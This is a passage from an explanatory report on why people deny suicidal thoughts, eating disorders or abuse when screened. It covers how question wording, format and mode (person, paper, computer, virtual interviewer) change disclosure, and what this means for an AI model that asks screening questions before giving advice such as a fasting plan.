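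That is weaker evidence against the question than it seems, because 88% of all the patients gave the same answer. Answering "not at all" multiplied the odds of suicide by about 0.8, the same as in the non-psychiatric groups of the meta-analysis. Also, only 19 of the 222 patients died within 30 days of answering. Another 62 died more than a year later, and a death that late is no evidence that an answer about two particular weeks was false.

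A "not at all" is more informative over a shorter period. In a study of 509,945 outpatients in four other US health systems, that answer preceded 39% of the 1,145 suicide attempts within 30 days of a completed form, and 28 of the 78 deaths by suicide (36%). Since 83% of all forms carried that answer, a form with it was a little under half as likely as the average form to be followed by an attempt or a death in the next month. The answer was less reassuring among the veterans, where it preceded 19 of the 31 deaths within 30 days, although these numbers are small. The veterans had mostly filled in the form at ordinary primary care visits, while more than half the forms in the other four systems came from people with a recent mental health diagnosis or treatment.

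Interviews with survivors help explain these answers. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes a psychologist's interviews with 26 patients in Washington State who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all". Many told her they had not been suicidal when they filled in the form. Some of them had answered only for that moment, although the form asks about the past two weeks. Several described an unplanned attempt after heavy drinking. A few had not thought the question described them, including a man who acts on suicidal feelings as soon as he has them. He would have answered no if asked beforehand whether he felt suicidal, but an emphatic yes if asked whether he felt emotionally overwhelmed. Others had suicidal thoughts and hid them. The researchers didn't count how many patients fell into each group, and survivors who agree to an interview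 may differ from people who refuse or die.

Suicidal thoughts can also come and go within a day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) had 54 adults with a recent suicide attempt rate their suicidal thoughts on a phone four times a day for 28 days. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* reports that about a third of the ratings differed from the previous one, made only hours earlier, by at least a standard deviation, which is a substantial change. A truthful no at lunchtime may therefore be out of date by the evening, and it would be risky for an assistant to store the answer and rely on it next week.

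People also leave out short-lived suicidal thoughts when asked about them later. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of studies that prompt people repeatedly in daily life, describes one in which 71% of adolescents reported suicidal thoughts in daily surveys, but only 45% reported them in an interview about the whole period. In another study, 58% of the depressed adults who had reported suicidal thoughts in the moment did not report them on a questionnaire.

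These gaps could reflect either poor recall or concealment. Shin, Gratch and Cha (2025), in *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, tried to find out which. They sent 80 adolescents five short surveys a day for two weeks, and 48 reported suicidal thoughts. The researchers then asked the same adolescents about the two weeks as a whole, using almost identical statements, once on a form and once in an interview. On the form, 42% of the 48 denied having had any suicidal thoughts, compared with 35% in the interview. This suggests that embarrassment in front of another person was not the main cause, since it should have produced more denials in the interview.

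The adolescents who denied suicidal thoughts on the form had reported fewer and milder ones, on about 5 occasions on average, compared with 21 for those who confirmed them. Shin and colleagues conclude that most of the under-reporting was probably not deliberate. They also note that the adolescents believed their later answers were accurate, but this is weaker evidence, since anyone hiding something from the researchers had little reason to admit it. Some of the denials concerned very slight thoughts, because anything above the lowest point on a seven-point scale counted as a suicidal thought.

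Some people say no because they don't think the question covers the thoughts they remember having. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 of 1,570 participants said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When the researchers then asked these 332 to choose the most extreme thought they had ever had from a list, 46 (14%) chose the thought that they should kill themselves or that maybe they should. Another 38% chose something more passive, such as wishing to be dead or to disappear. These participants weren't concealing much, since they disclosed the thought once they saw it on the list.

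### When people know and say no

Nondisclosure differs from these honest errors in that the person knows they have suicidal thoughts and still says no. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked people whether they had done this. Adults with suicidal thoughts in the past six months had answered surveys on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If they rated active suicidal thoughts as moderate or stronger, a member of the research team tried to call them. Afterwards, 81 participants remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 48 (59%) said they had hidden the thoughts or rated them lower than was accurate, and 26 had done so more than once.

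This is the share who misreported at least once in up to 90 surveys, so the rate for any single answer must have been lower. It also combines complete concealment with understatement, and the two would affect screening differently. A user who answers 2 instead of 4 has still indicated that something is wrong, and an assistant with a low cut-off could act on that. But the figure may also be too low, because it relies on people admitting to the researchers that they had misreported, and some may not have done so.

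The most widely quoted estimate of how often people deny suicidal thoughts when asked directly comes from *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021), a review of 22 papers. It found that about half of the people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the week or month before, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide.

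Researchers can count a denial as false only if the same person admits to suicidal thoughts elsewhere. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes one of the studies in the review, in which nearly 60% of the people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than a day later. Hardly anyone forgets such thoughts overnight, although they may have passed. The estimate that half of patients deny suicidal thoughts could be too low or too high. This method misses people who deny the thoughts everywhere, so the true share would be higher. It also counts people who had forgotten the thoughts or whose answer had changed, so the share of deliberate denials would be lower.

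Suicidal thoughts can change between screenings, but a patient who has truthfully reported a past suicide attempt can't later truthfully deny it. Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, looked for such denials at a children's hospital in Chicago that gives the ASQ to every patient aged ten or over. One of the four ASQ questions asks whether the patient has ever tried to kill themselves. Staff rescreened 339 patients who had previously said yes, over about 500 visits. In 140 of those visits, or 28%, the patient said no.

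The researchers then read the records and found 26 cases in which the original yes was wrong, because staff had made an error, the patient had misunderstood the question, or the patient had planned an attempt without making one. Excluding those cases, patients denied a recorded attempt at about 24% of the repeat visits. In 40 of the remaining 114 denials, staff assessed the patient anyway, often because they knew the history or saw other warning signs. In the other 74, staff did not assess the patient further.

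Of those 74 visits, 69 were for a medical complaint rather than a psychiatric or social one. A teenager who comes in with a broken wrist may not want to discuss a suicide attempt from two years ago. Similarly, a user who wants help with something else may not want to answer a question about their mental health. In 35 of the 74 cases, staff had also failed to follow up the original yes, so these patients had already learned that telling the truth brought no help. The records can't show whether that was why they said no the second time.

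Validation studies leave out the share of people with the condition who are open with the interviewer, but these estimates can stand in for it. If a questionnaire has a published sensitivity of 90% and 76% of the people at risk are open, as at the repeat visits in Chicago, its true sensitivity is about 68%, so it misses almost one person in three rather than one in ten. If only half are open, as in Obegi's review, its true sensitivity is 45%. That second figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that anyone who deceives the interviewer also says no on the form, which wasn't true of the people who told an app and then denied it by phone.

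### People who have never told anyone

Other studies have measured how many people have ever told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues combined 94 such studies, with more than a million participants, in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* and found that 46% had told someone. The results varied so widely that the figure in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 82%. People who had died by suicide were less likely to have told anyone than people in community samples.

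The other 54% would not necessarily say no to a screening question, because people who have told nobody about suicidal thoughts may still report them in a survey. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues (2018) analysed the answers of 14,322 adults from one region of the Netherlands. In the past year, 719 of them had seriously thought about ending their lives, and 348 of these, or 48%, had discussed it with nobody. All 348 still disclosed the thoughts on the questionnaire, which had no consequences for them.

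This is the most encouraging result for an assistant that asks questions. People who have told no one they know may still answer a form truthfully, and some people confide only in a chatbot. But the survey can't show how many people with suicidal thoughts answered no. Another 298 people declined to answer, a large number compared with the 719 who said yes, and 61% of those invited didn't take part.

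In the Dutch survey, people with frequent suicidal thoughts or severe distress were more likely to have talked to someone, and people with few social contacts were less likely. Milder cases were also harder to find among the adolescents in New York. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person with occasional thoughts can still get worse, and the patients in Berman's records were plainly not mild cases.

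Some people haven't told anyone about their suicidal thoughts because nobody asked. In *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, Hom, Stanley and colleagues surveyed 306 students who had ever had such thoughts. Only 63% recalled being asked about them. Those who had been asked said they answered most accurately when a mental health professional asked. But this accuracy is self-reported, and students who talk to a psychologist have often gone there to discuss suicidal thoughts, unlike users who ask an assistant for a diet plan or help with a short story.

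### Partner abuse, eating disorders and alcohol

The figure of one half is for suicidal thoughts and shouldn't be applied to other vulnerabilities. For partner abuse, the closest figure is the 19% of abused women whom the HARK missed, but that doesn't measure how many women conceal abuse. These women disclosed it on the longer questionnaire in the same study, so the HARK probably missed many of them because of what it asked.

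The SCOFF missed 46% of cases in the general population. These include people who gave one worrying answer when the rule required two, and people who don't regard their eating as a disorder. With eating disorders, failure to recognise the problem may matter as much as concealment. The laboratory tests for alcohol on patients awaiting cancer surgery gave results too inconsistent to show how many had concealed their drinking.

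### Why people say no

Shame is the most consistent reason. Stigma was the most common barrier among the students Hom and colleagues surveyed. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* cites earlier interviews in which veterans described suicidal thoughts as shameful or too private to share with strangers. One of the patients in Washington State hated the idea of having suicidal thoughts on record because it would make him or her look crazy. In *Psychiatric News*, Obegi also lists patients' fear that a clinician will think they are weak or want attention.

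The other main reason people at risk say no is fear of what would follow a yes. Patients in Washington State worried about handcuffs, sirens, a phone call to a spouse and a stay in hospital. Several had been through it before. One woman said that clinicians suggested hospital almost immediately whenever things became difficult, although hospital had not been good for her and she expected another stay to make things worse. These patients feared losing control over their lives, and they described this as a likely result of answering honestly.

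In Knorr and Ammerman's study, 70% to 80% of the participants who had thought about hiding or understating their suicidal thoughts wanted to avoid a call from the researchers. Half or slightly more feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared being taken to hospital against their will. The researchers had explained beforehand that they would never send anyone to a participant's home because of a survey answer alone. They made 78 check-in calls during the study and never had to involve the police or arrange a hospital stay. The explanation evidently didn't reassure everyone, and even the prospect of a friendly phone call was enough to change people's answers, much as soldiers report fewer symptoms when their names are on the form.

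People also say no for reasons other than protecting themselves. Some patients in Washington State wanted to spare others worry. One wanted her clinicians to feel that the treatment was working even when it wasn't. Another, who drank heavily, expected her clinicians to say that such feelings were normal for an alcoholic and that they couldn't help her.

The same patients said it would have been easier to say yes to a person who listened to the end, showed concern and didn't panic. The students named emotional support and the wish to be understood as reasons to say yes, and a few of Knorr and Ammerman's participants found it easier to be honest because they knew someone would call. An assistant can't put anyone in hospital, which may remove one of the strongest reasons to lie. But a user may not know who reads the conversation, and an assistant that answers a yes with only a helpline number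 could easily come across as the overreaction these patients had learned to avoid.

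## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The developer of an assistant controls how it words a question, even though they can't remove a user's shame or fear. Even someone willing to tell the truth can answer no to a question they would have answered yes to if it had been worded differently.

### Questions that expect a no

Every yes-or-no question leans towards one of the two answers. "Are you feeling low?" invites a yes, and "Not feeling low?" invites a no. The words "any", "ever" and "at all" also tilt a question towards a no because they belong in negative sentences. A patient might say "I don't have any plans" but would never say "I have any plans".

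In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) studied video recordings of 319 appointments in UK psychiatric clinics. Psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts on 83 occasions. They always opened with a yes-or-no question, and three-quarters of these questions were worded to invite a no.

| The question leaned towards | Times asked | Patient said no | Patient said yes | Patient answered with a story |
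|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 62 | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Yes | 21 | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

Patients said yes about four times as often when the question was worded to invite a yes. After a no, the psychiatrist usually moved on to another topic, so the first answer was usually final.

Because this was not an experiment, the psychiatrists may have worded the question to suit the patient. McCabe and colleagues found no significant sign that patients with more suicidal thoughts were asked more yes-leaning questions, but 83 questions are too few to rule it out. The questions also differed in content. "Do you feel life is not worth living?" applies to more people than "No thoughts of harming yourself?", which could explain some of the extra yeses.

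The later study *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) found an even larger gap in an English emergency department. All the patients were there because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so there was usually something to disclose. Patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm after 2 of 26 questions that invited a no, compared with 12 of 20 that invited a yes. In 7 of 20 cases where a patient said no to a no-inviting question, the answer looked unconvincing because the patient showed several signs of withdrawal, such as looking away or speaking very quietly. An assistant that reads only typed text would miss these signs.

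The best evidence that a single word can matter comes from a randomised trial of ordinary doctor's visits, *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007). It included 20 US family doctors and 224 patients who had listed their concerns on a form before the visit. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to ask either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else". The "something" question eliminated 78% of the concerns that would otherwise have gone unaddressed. The "anything" question had no clear effect, and neither question made visits longer.

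These patients wanted to talk about their concerns, since they had just written them down. The trial therefore shows that "any" can keep people from mentioning things they are willing to discuss, but not that "some" would get them to reveal a secret. Rewording the question is still an easy improvement for an assistant. The fasting question, "Have you ever had an eating disorder?", leans towards a no because of "ever". "Have you had an eating disorder at some point in your life?" covers the same period without that word.

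Clinicians sometimes introduce a sensitive question with a remark that makes it seem normal to answer yes. In one of the recorded appointments, the psychiatrist mentioned stressful times and then asked, "Any thoughts of harming yourself?" The patient immediately said no. One exchange can't show whether these remarks help, and the patient may have had no thoughts of self-harm. But a developer who adds a kind remark could easily undo its effect by starting the next question with "any".

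### Two questions in one

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 combines thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of hurting oneself in one question. An elderly patient who feels ready to die and a teenager who wants to hurt themselves can both truthfully tick "several days", and the form doesn't show which thought each of them had.

The Columbia scale separates these thoughts and grades their severity. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* (Chung, Hanley and colleagues, 2023) compared the scale with item 9 of the PHQ-9 in 2,677 US outpatients with mood disorders. Item 9 flagged 846 patients (32%), and the Columbia scale flagged 312 (12%). About 230 were positive on both, so nearly three-quarters of the patients item 9 flagged were negative on the Columbia scale.

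*Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk* (2015) reports a similar pattern among 1,416 patients at a psychiatric clinic in Ohio. Item 9 was positive for 24% of them and the Columbia scale for 6%, while clinicians judged 1.4% to be at risk. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (2019) states that most positive answers to item 9 are not associated with suicidality, and that researchers increasingly use a version of the form that omits the item.

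Even a broad question like item 9 can miss people. In Ohio, it identified 78 of the 85 patients whom the Columbia scale flagged, but in the larger study it missed a quarter of those the scale flagged. Agreement improved when Chung and colleagues used only the Columbia question about suicidal thoughts, so the full scale had probably flagged some of the missed patients for past behaviour, which item 9 doesn't cover.

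For an assistant, the false alarms may be tolerable, but the ambiguity makes it harder to choose a response. Someone who feels life has lost its point and someone who is planning to hurt themselves need different replies, and the assistant can't tell them apart from a yes to the combined question. Asking two separate questions would distinguish them but add one more exchange.

### What period the question covers, and what it counts

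McCabe and colleagues found that 18 of the 46 yes-or-no questions clinicians asked in the emergency department were limited to a very short period, with phrases such as "at the moment" or "overnight", so even a truthful no could soon be out of date. Asking patients to predict their own behaviour also worked badly. One man said he would like to say no but couldn't guarantee it. When a clinician instead asked a woman whether she was scared she might hurt herself, she said yes immediately.

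A long period has a different drawback, because people have to decide whether something old still counts. The same people can also answer differently when both the period and the content of a question change. In *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, six airline pilots reported on item 9 that they had had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. When interviewers asked them whether they had ever thought about hurting or killing themselves, two said yes, two said only in the past, and two said no. Although "ever" includes the past two weeks, the two who said no could have answered both questions truthfully if they had thought about being better off dead but never about self-harm.

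People also disagree about what they are supposed to count. The PHQ-9 asks how often a problem has "bothered" the patient. *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions* (Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues, 2025) asked 503 members of the US public and 349 people with depression to imagine that they overslept nearly every day but didn't mind. The correct answer is "not at all", because oversleeping hasn't bothered them. Only 55% of the public and 16% of the depressed group chose it. Three-quarters of the depressed group chose "nearly every day", the highest-scoring answer.

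Clinicians and patients can also interpret the same score differently. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) found that 79% of 87 mental health clinicians thought the score measured severity alone, while only 11% of 1,408 patients said they had answered based on severity alone.

This confusion may matter less than it seems to. Panayiotou and colleagues found that total scores didn't differ between people who read the instructions in different ways. The accuracy studies of the PHQ-9 also included people who misread it, so the published sensitivity and specificity already reflect their misreadings. A newly written question hasn't been through such studies, so nobody knows how many people misread it or how that affects the result.

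### Labels and behaviours

People asked "Have you ever made a suicide attempt?" have to decide for themselves what counts as an attempt. Researchers count an act as one if it could have caused death and the person had some intention of dying, but the question doesn't include that definition. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* also asked participants to describe what had happened, and trained coders classified the descriptions. By the researchers' definition, 10.7% of the participants who had said yes had not made an attempt, and 6.4% of those who had said no had made one.

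The researchers also asked more specific questions that stated the definition and offered separate options for attempts that the person or someone else had stopped. The share of false yeses fell to 4.8% and the share of false noes to 4.2%. The improvement could have come from the definition, the extra options or both.

Asking about a "plan" worked much less well than asking about an "attempt". Of the 176 people who had thought about suicide but never acted on it, and who denied ever having made a plan, 65% had thought of a method. Of those in this group who answered a question about preparations, 29% had made some. An assistant that asks "Do you have a plan?" and treats a no as reassuring would miss many people who have taken the first steps.

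The same reasoning favours asking about specific acts when the subject is abuse. A person can answer "Has your partner hit you?" from memory alone, but to answer "Have you been abused?" they must judge their partner, and perhaps the whole relationship. The HARK and the HITS ask about acts. However, a woman whose partner controls her life without hitting her might say yes when asked if she has been abused, and the HITS can miss her.

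A yes-or-no format also leaves no room for answers such as "a little" or "in the past", so users have to decide whether their experience is serious enough for a yes. *Measuring the suicidal mind* tested many candidate questions for the Suicidality Scale, an eight-question measure for adolescents and adults, and found that no two-option question was valid enough to keep.

The order of questions matters most when one answer decides whether the next question is asked. In the attempt study, the researchers asked everyone the specific questions, even people who had said no to the general one, which is how they found the false noes. The psychiatrists in the UK clinics asked the general question first and stopped if the patient said no. An assistant that asks only one or two questions would do better to start with a specific one.

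### When the assistant writes its own question

A questionnaire's accuracy figures apply to the exact words researchers tested. Even a faithful translation, such as the Urdu version of the ASQ, needs a new test. If a language model composes a new question for each user, each of those questions is untested.

Paraphrasing a question can change what it asks. *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools* (2025) describes a system that turns items from the SCL-90, a 90-item symptom checklist, into friendlier conversation. Instead of "Do you often feel nervous or easily agitated?", it might ask "How do you react when you are under stress lately?" The new question assumes that the user is under stress and no longer asks how often they feel nervous. Someone who is anxious every day for no obvious reason could answer "I go for a run", which would be hard to score. The paper maintains that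 the rewording preserves validity, citing interviews with 11 counsellors and psychiatrists who liked the approach, but their approval can't show whether answers to the two questions agree.

Developers can measure how much a model's wording varies, but a general similarity score may miss the differences that matter. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model reworded ten interview questions for each participant, and the researchers scored how similar the questions were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Questions on the same topic averaged 0.61 and questions on different topics 0.34, which the researchers took as a sign of stability. The model evidently kept to its topics, but changing "some" to "any" would probably barely affect such a score.

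Some evidence suggests that AI interviewers avoid crude leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026) used another model to check two AI interviewers' questions for new content, hidden assumptions and implied judgements. Only two questions from one interviewer and three from the other received the lowest grade. However, these interviews were open-ended, and a question can pass such a check and still steer people towards answering "no".

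In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), six clinicians and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, conducted psychiatric interviews with patients simulated by another model. GPT-4o began 77% of its questions in yes-or-no form, compared with 34% for the clinicians. It also tended to ask two things at once. For example, it asked whether the patient had ever seen a doctor about their anxiety or was seeking help for the first time, and a "yes" could mean either.

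The simplest remedy is to have the assistant ask a fixed question word for word. It can still explain a term if the user asks. The chatbot in *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) does this with the PHQ-9, and its scores agree closely with those from the written form. Fixed wording also lets a developer measure how a question performs, which is impossible if every user gets a different one.

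### Reading a reply such as "not really"

About a quarter of the patients in the UK clinics answered the question about suicidal thoughts with a story instead of a yes or a no. McCabe and colleagues found that these stories conveyed some suicidal thoughts, yet the psychiatrists kept pressing for a clear answer. One woman, in tears, said she would like it all to stop sometimes. Her psychiatrist asked twice more about wanting to die, and she said she didn't really know. The psychiatrist then suggested that she had never done anything to harm herself. She said no, and the psychiatrist went on to other symptoms.

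GPT-4o handled one such reply even worse. It again combined two questions, asking a simulated patient about self-harm and about life not being worth living. The patient said "not really", then added that they sometimes got tired of everything but weren't going to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply in the same case spent six turns following it up. In six of its ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging what the patient had disclosed. Shi and colleagues ran only a small pilot with an old model, so current assistants may well do better.

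The same study found a second way for a model to turn an unclear conversation into a no. GPT-4o also filled in a form about each of its interviews. For topics that nobody had raised, it still gave a definite answer 21 times out of 37, and the answer was always no. Nearly all of these guesses were right because no was the common answer for those topics. An assistant that assumes users are healthy will also be right most of the time, but it will miss the vulnerable users the gate is meant to detect.

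The result also depends on which model scores the replies. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 openly available models score 189 interviews for depression, using 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method. The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, while lasting differences between the participants accounted for 10.5%.

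Models that rank people equally well can still have very different thresholds for flagging them. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking depressed participants above the others. But among 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom screened positive on the PHQ-8, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When the models answered with letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day", reversing the letters changed the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Telling the models to count a symptom only if the participant had explicitly reported it lowered the share by a median of 27 points. Developers have to decide whether to include this second instruction, which treats unmentioned symptoms as absent.

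A developer can correct part of this. When Lin used 40 participants with known PHQ-8 results to reset each rater's cut-off, accuracy rose from about 60% to 75% and disagreement between raters halved. Two raters still disagreed about one participant in five. Many of the models were small, and they read whole interviews, so a leading model reading a one-line reply would probably be more consistent. However, Lin found that larger models were better at ranking people but no better at deciding how many to flag. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* reports that ChatGPT agreed well with experts on total depression scores but did worse than experts on individual symptoms. Errors on individual symptoms could cancel out in a total score, but not in a gate that depends on one reply.

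A model may also base its judgment on the questions rather than the user's answers. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) found that, in three collections of depression interviews, models given only the interviewer's questions often detected depression at least as well as models given only the participant's answers. These models relied on recurring questions in the interview script. If an assistant asks about self-harm mainly when earlier messages suggest risk, a model that scores the conversation could treat the question as evidence of risk, whatever the user replied.

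A cautious rule would treat only a clear no as a no. The ASQ counts a refusal to answer as positive, and an assistant could treat "not really" the same way, or ask one follow-up question before deciding. Either choice would restrict some users who were just speaking casually.

### Three wordings of the fasting question

Suppose the assistant could ask about eating disorders in one of three ways before it provides the five-day fasting plan:

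- **A:** "Have you ever had an eating disorder?"
- **B:** "You don't have any problems with eating at the moment, do you?"
- **C:** "In the past three months, have there been times when you lost control over how much you ate?"

The table gives the answers that four invented users would probably give if none of them wanted to hide anything.

| User | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from anorexia ten years ago | Yes | No | No |
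| Binges every week, has never seen a doctor | Probably no | Probably no | Yes |
| Eats very little and sees the weight loss as a success | No | No | No |
| In treatment for bulimia and still binges | Yes | Yes, if willing to contradict the assistant | Yes |

Wording B is the worst of the three because it covers only the present and its use of "any" strongly encourages users to answer no. Wording A works only if users accept a label, so it misses a man who binges but has never thought of it as an illness. Wording C identifies him because it describes what he does, but it misses a woman who has recovered from anorexia.

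Asking both A and C, and restricting the plan after a yes to either, would identify three of the four, but the third user in the table would still get the plan. A question about recent weight loss, which the SCOFF includes, might identify her, but it would also flag many people who have dieted without being ill. The three questions together would be a new instrument, and its sensitivity would be unknown until someone tested it against a proper interview.

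## Answering a person, a form or a chatbot

A question about eating disorders can be asked by a nurse, on a paper form or in a chat window. Researchers call this the mode of administration, and since the 1970s they have studied whether people are more truthful with a machine than with a person. People seem to admit more when they believe nobody is watching. It is less clear whether a computer has any advantage over a private paper form, and hardly any good experiments have tested current chatbots.

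### Computers and paper forms

The best-known result in favour of computers comes from a 1995 US survey of teenage boys. Turner, Ku and colleagues, who published it in 1998, randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to answer on paper or on a computer that played the questions through headphones. Estimated rates of same-sex contact, injecting drugs and sexual contact with someone who injects drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group, which also reported several other risky behaviours more often.

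Neither group had to tell an interviewer anything, so the paper form should already have removed much of the embarrassment. But all three behaviours are uncommon, so a few extra admissions can triple the estimate. Part of the gap may also reflect reading ability rather than honesty. Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) noted that a paper form can be hard for teenagers who read poorly, a difficulty that the headphones removed.

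The average effect across many studies is much smaller. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 460 comparisons between paper and computer questionnaires, from 48 samples with about 125,000 participants. People reported sensitive behaviour 1.19 times as often on a computer as on paper.

| Subject | Computer ÷ paper | If 100 people report it on paper, this many would on a computer |
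|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 1.29 | 129 |
| Alcohol, tobacco and drugs | 1.17 | 117 |
| Offences | 1.14 | 114 |
| Abuse, and suicide plans or attempts | 1.07 | 107 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, and the last row is the closest to what an assistant would ask about. Suppose half of the people at risk admit it on paper. A ratio of 1.19 would raise that share to about 60%, and a ratio of 1.07 to about 54%, so at least two in five people at risk would still say no.

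Some conditions favour an assistant. The predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when other participants were nearby, and most users are presumably alone when they type. The ratio was also higher for more sensitive behaviours. But Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys, because earlier research suggested that a computer makes no difference when people can be identified, and many users of an assistant are logged in to an account. The analysis also left out psychiatric patients with severe illness, and the typical participant was about 19.

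In most of these studies, researchers assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. A few studies tested this assumption against outside evidence, and Gnambs and Kaspar describe the results as encouraging. In one study, people's reports of drug use matched biological tests better when they answered on a computer than on paper. In another, which checked answers against university records, former students hid bad grades less often in a web survey than on the telephone.

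Machines compare more favourably with a human interviewer. In an earlier review of seven studies, cited by Gnambs and Kaspar, people reported illicit drug use about 1.3 times as often when they filled in the answers themselves as when an interviewer asked. Paper forms have this advantage too, so it seems to come mostly from removing the interviewer.

### Studies that found no advantage

People sometimes disclose less on a computer than on paper. In 1996, researchers gave 368 students at four education centres around Minneapolis the same questions on paper or on a computer. The questions covered drugs, sex, crime, self-harm, violence at home and sexual abuse. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* reports that the students who used paper disclosed most behaviours more often. One possible reason, which Gnambs and Kaspar mention, is that people sitting close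 together can see each other's screens.

People may be about as candid about their mental health on a computer as on paper. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* tested the idea that people are more candid online because they feel they have more privacy. It compared computer and paper versions of personality tests, tests of how much people flatter themselves in their answers, and questionnaires about psychological symptoms. The symptom questionnaires alone had 16,034 participants. The overall effect was 0.01, which is practically nothing.

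These two meta-analyses don't necessarily contradict each other. Gnambs and Kaspar counted admissions of particular acts, some illegal, while symptom questionnaires cover sleep, worry and mood. Most people may have little reason to lie about how they sleep. An assistant's question about an eating disorder or a suicide attempt falls somewhere between these two kinds of question.

Computers may also have lost an early advantage as people got used to them. In the American studies, the predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers made a survey seem more important in the early 1990s, when they were a novelty. They add that the spread of web surveys might explain the later rise. The pattern explains only a small part of the differences between samples. The surveys end in 2010, so they can't show how people behave with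 a chatbot they use every day.

### A virtual interviewer that nobody is watching

Unlike a computer form, a chatbot responds to each answer. Research on virtual interviewers, animated characters that ask questions aloud, is a closer comparison. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues distinguish between having another person in the room and believing that someone is judging the answers as they come. They describe an older survey method in which an interviewer reads out the question and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even with the interviewer present.

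Their experiment, published in 2014, isolated the effect of the belief. They recruited 239 adults through online advertisements for an interview about their wellbeing with a character that nodded, asked follow-up questions and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that the character was fully automatic, and the others that a colleague in another room would watch them and choose what it said. Independently of what they told participants, a hidden operator controlled the character in some sessions and software ran it in the rest.

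Participants who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged than the others were (average score 16.5 versus 18.6). They also scored lower on a test of how much they wanted to make a good impression (56.3 versus 59.8). Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had been told about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

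These differences are fairly small, and the second only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also dropped more than a third of the people they had recruited, including those who didn't believe what they had been told about the character, which may have made the two groups less comparable. Both scores came from questionnaires after the interview, so they measure how people felt, not how much they revealed. However, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same institute, states that the participants who believed the character was automated also disclosed more personal details.

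The experiment compared a machine with a machine operated by a stranger, so it can't show whether either would do better than a sympathetic nurse or a plain form. Lucas and colleagues did compare the virtual interviewer with a form, in a study of 24 soldiers who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress, first on an anonymous computer form and then in a conversation with the interviewer. They reported an average of 0.33 symptoms on the form and 0.79 to the interviewer.

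However, the wording also differed. The form asked for a yes or no, while the interviewer asked, for example, "Can you tell me about any times recently when you felt jumpy?" That question suggests there is something to tell. Lucas and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 126 soldiers and veterans, using the interviewer's wording in both versions. The averages were now 1.05 on the form and 1.21 in the interview, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

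Among participants with milder symptoms, the gap was larger, 0.17 compared with 0.53. This could mean that a conversation brings out problems that a form misses, but everyone had filled in the anonymous form first, so they had already thought about the questions before the interview. They could also describe their experiences freely in the interview, and coders then decided whether each answer counted as a symptom. The coders may have counted vague stories that participants wouldn't have ticked as a yes on the form.

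Users may also want to look good to a machine that behaves like a person. Gratch and colleagues warn that people sometimes treat computers as human and try to impress them. They cite a study in which patients' answers became more self-flattering over time with a virtual character and less so with a text-based system. Lucas and colleagues instead expect people to disclose more once they feel a connection. If both are partly right, a lonely user might answer a friendly assistant more honestly, while a user who has come to want its approval might answer less honestly. Asking the screening question in plain text would at least avoid adding a face and a voice.

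### HopeBot and other chatbots

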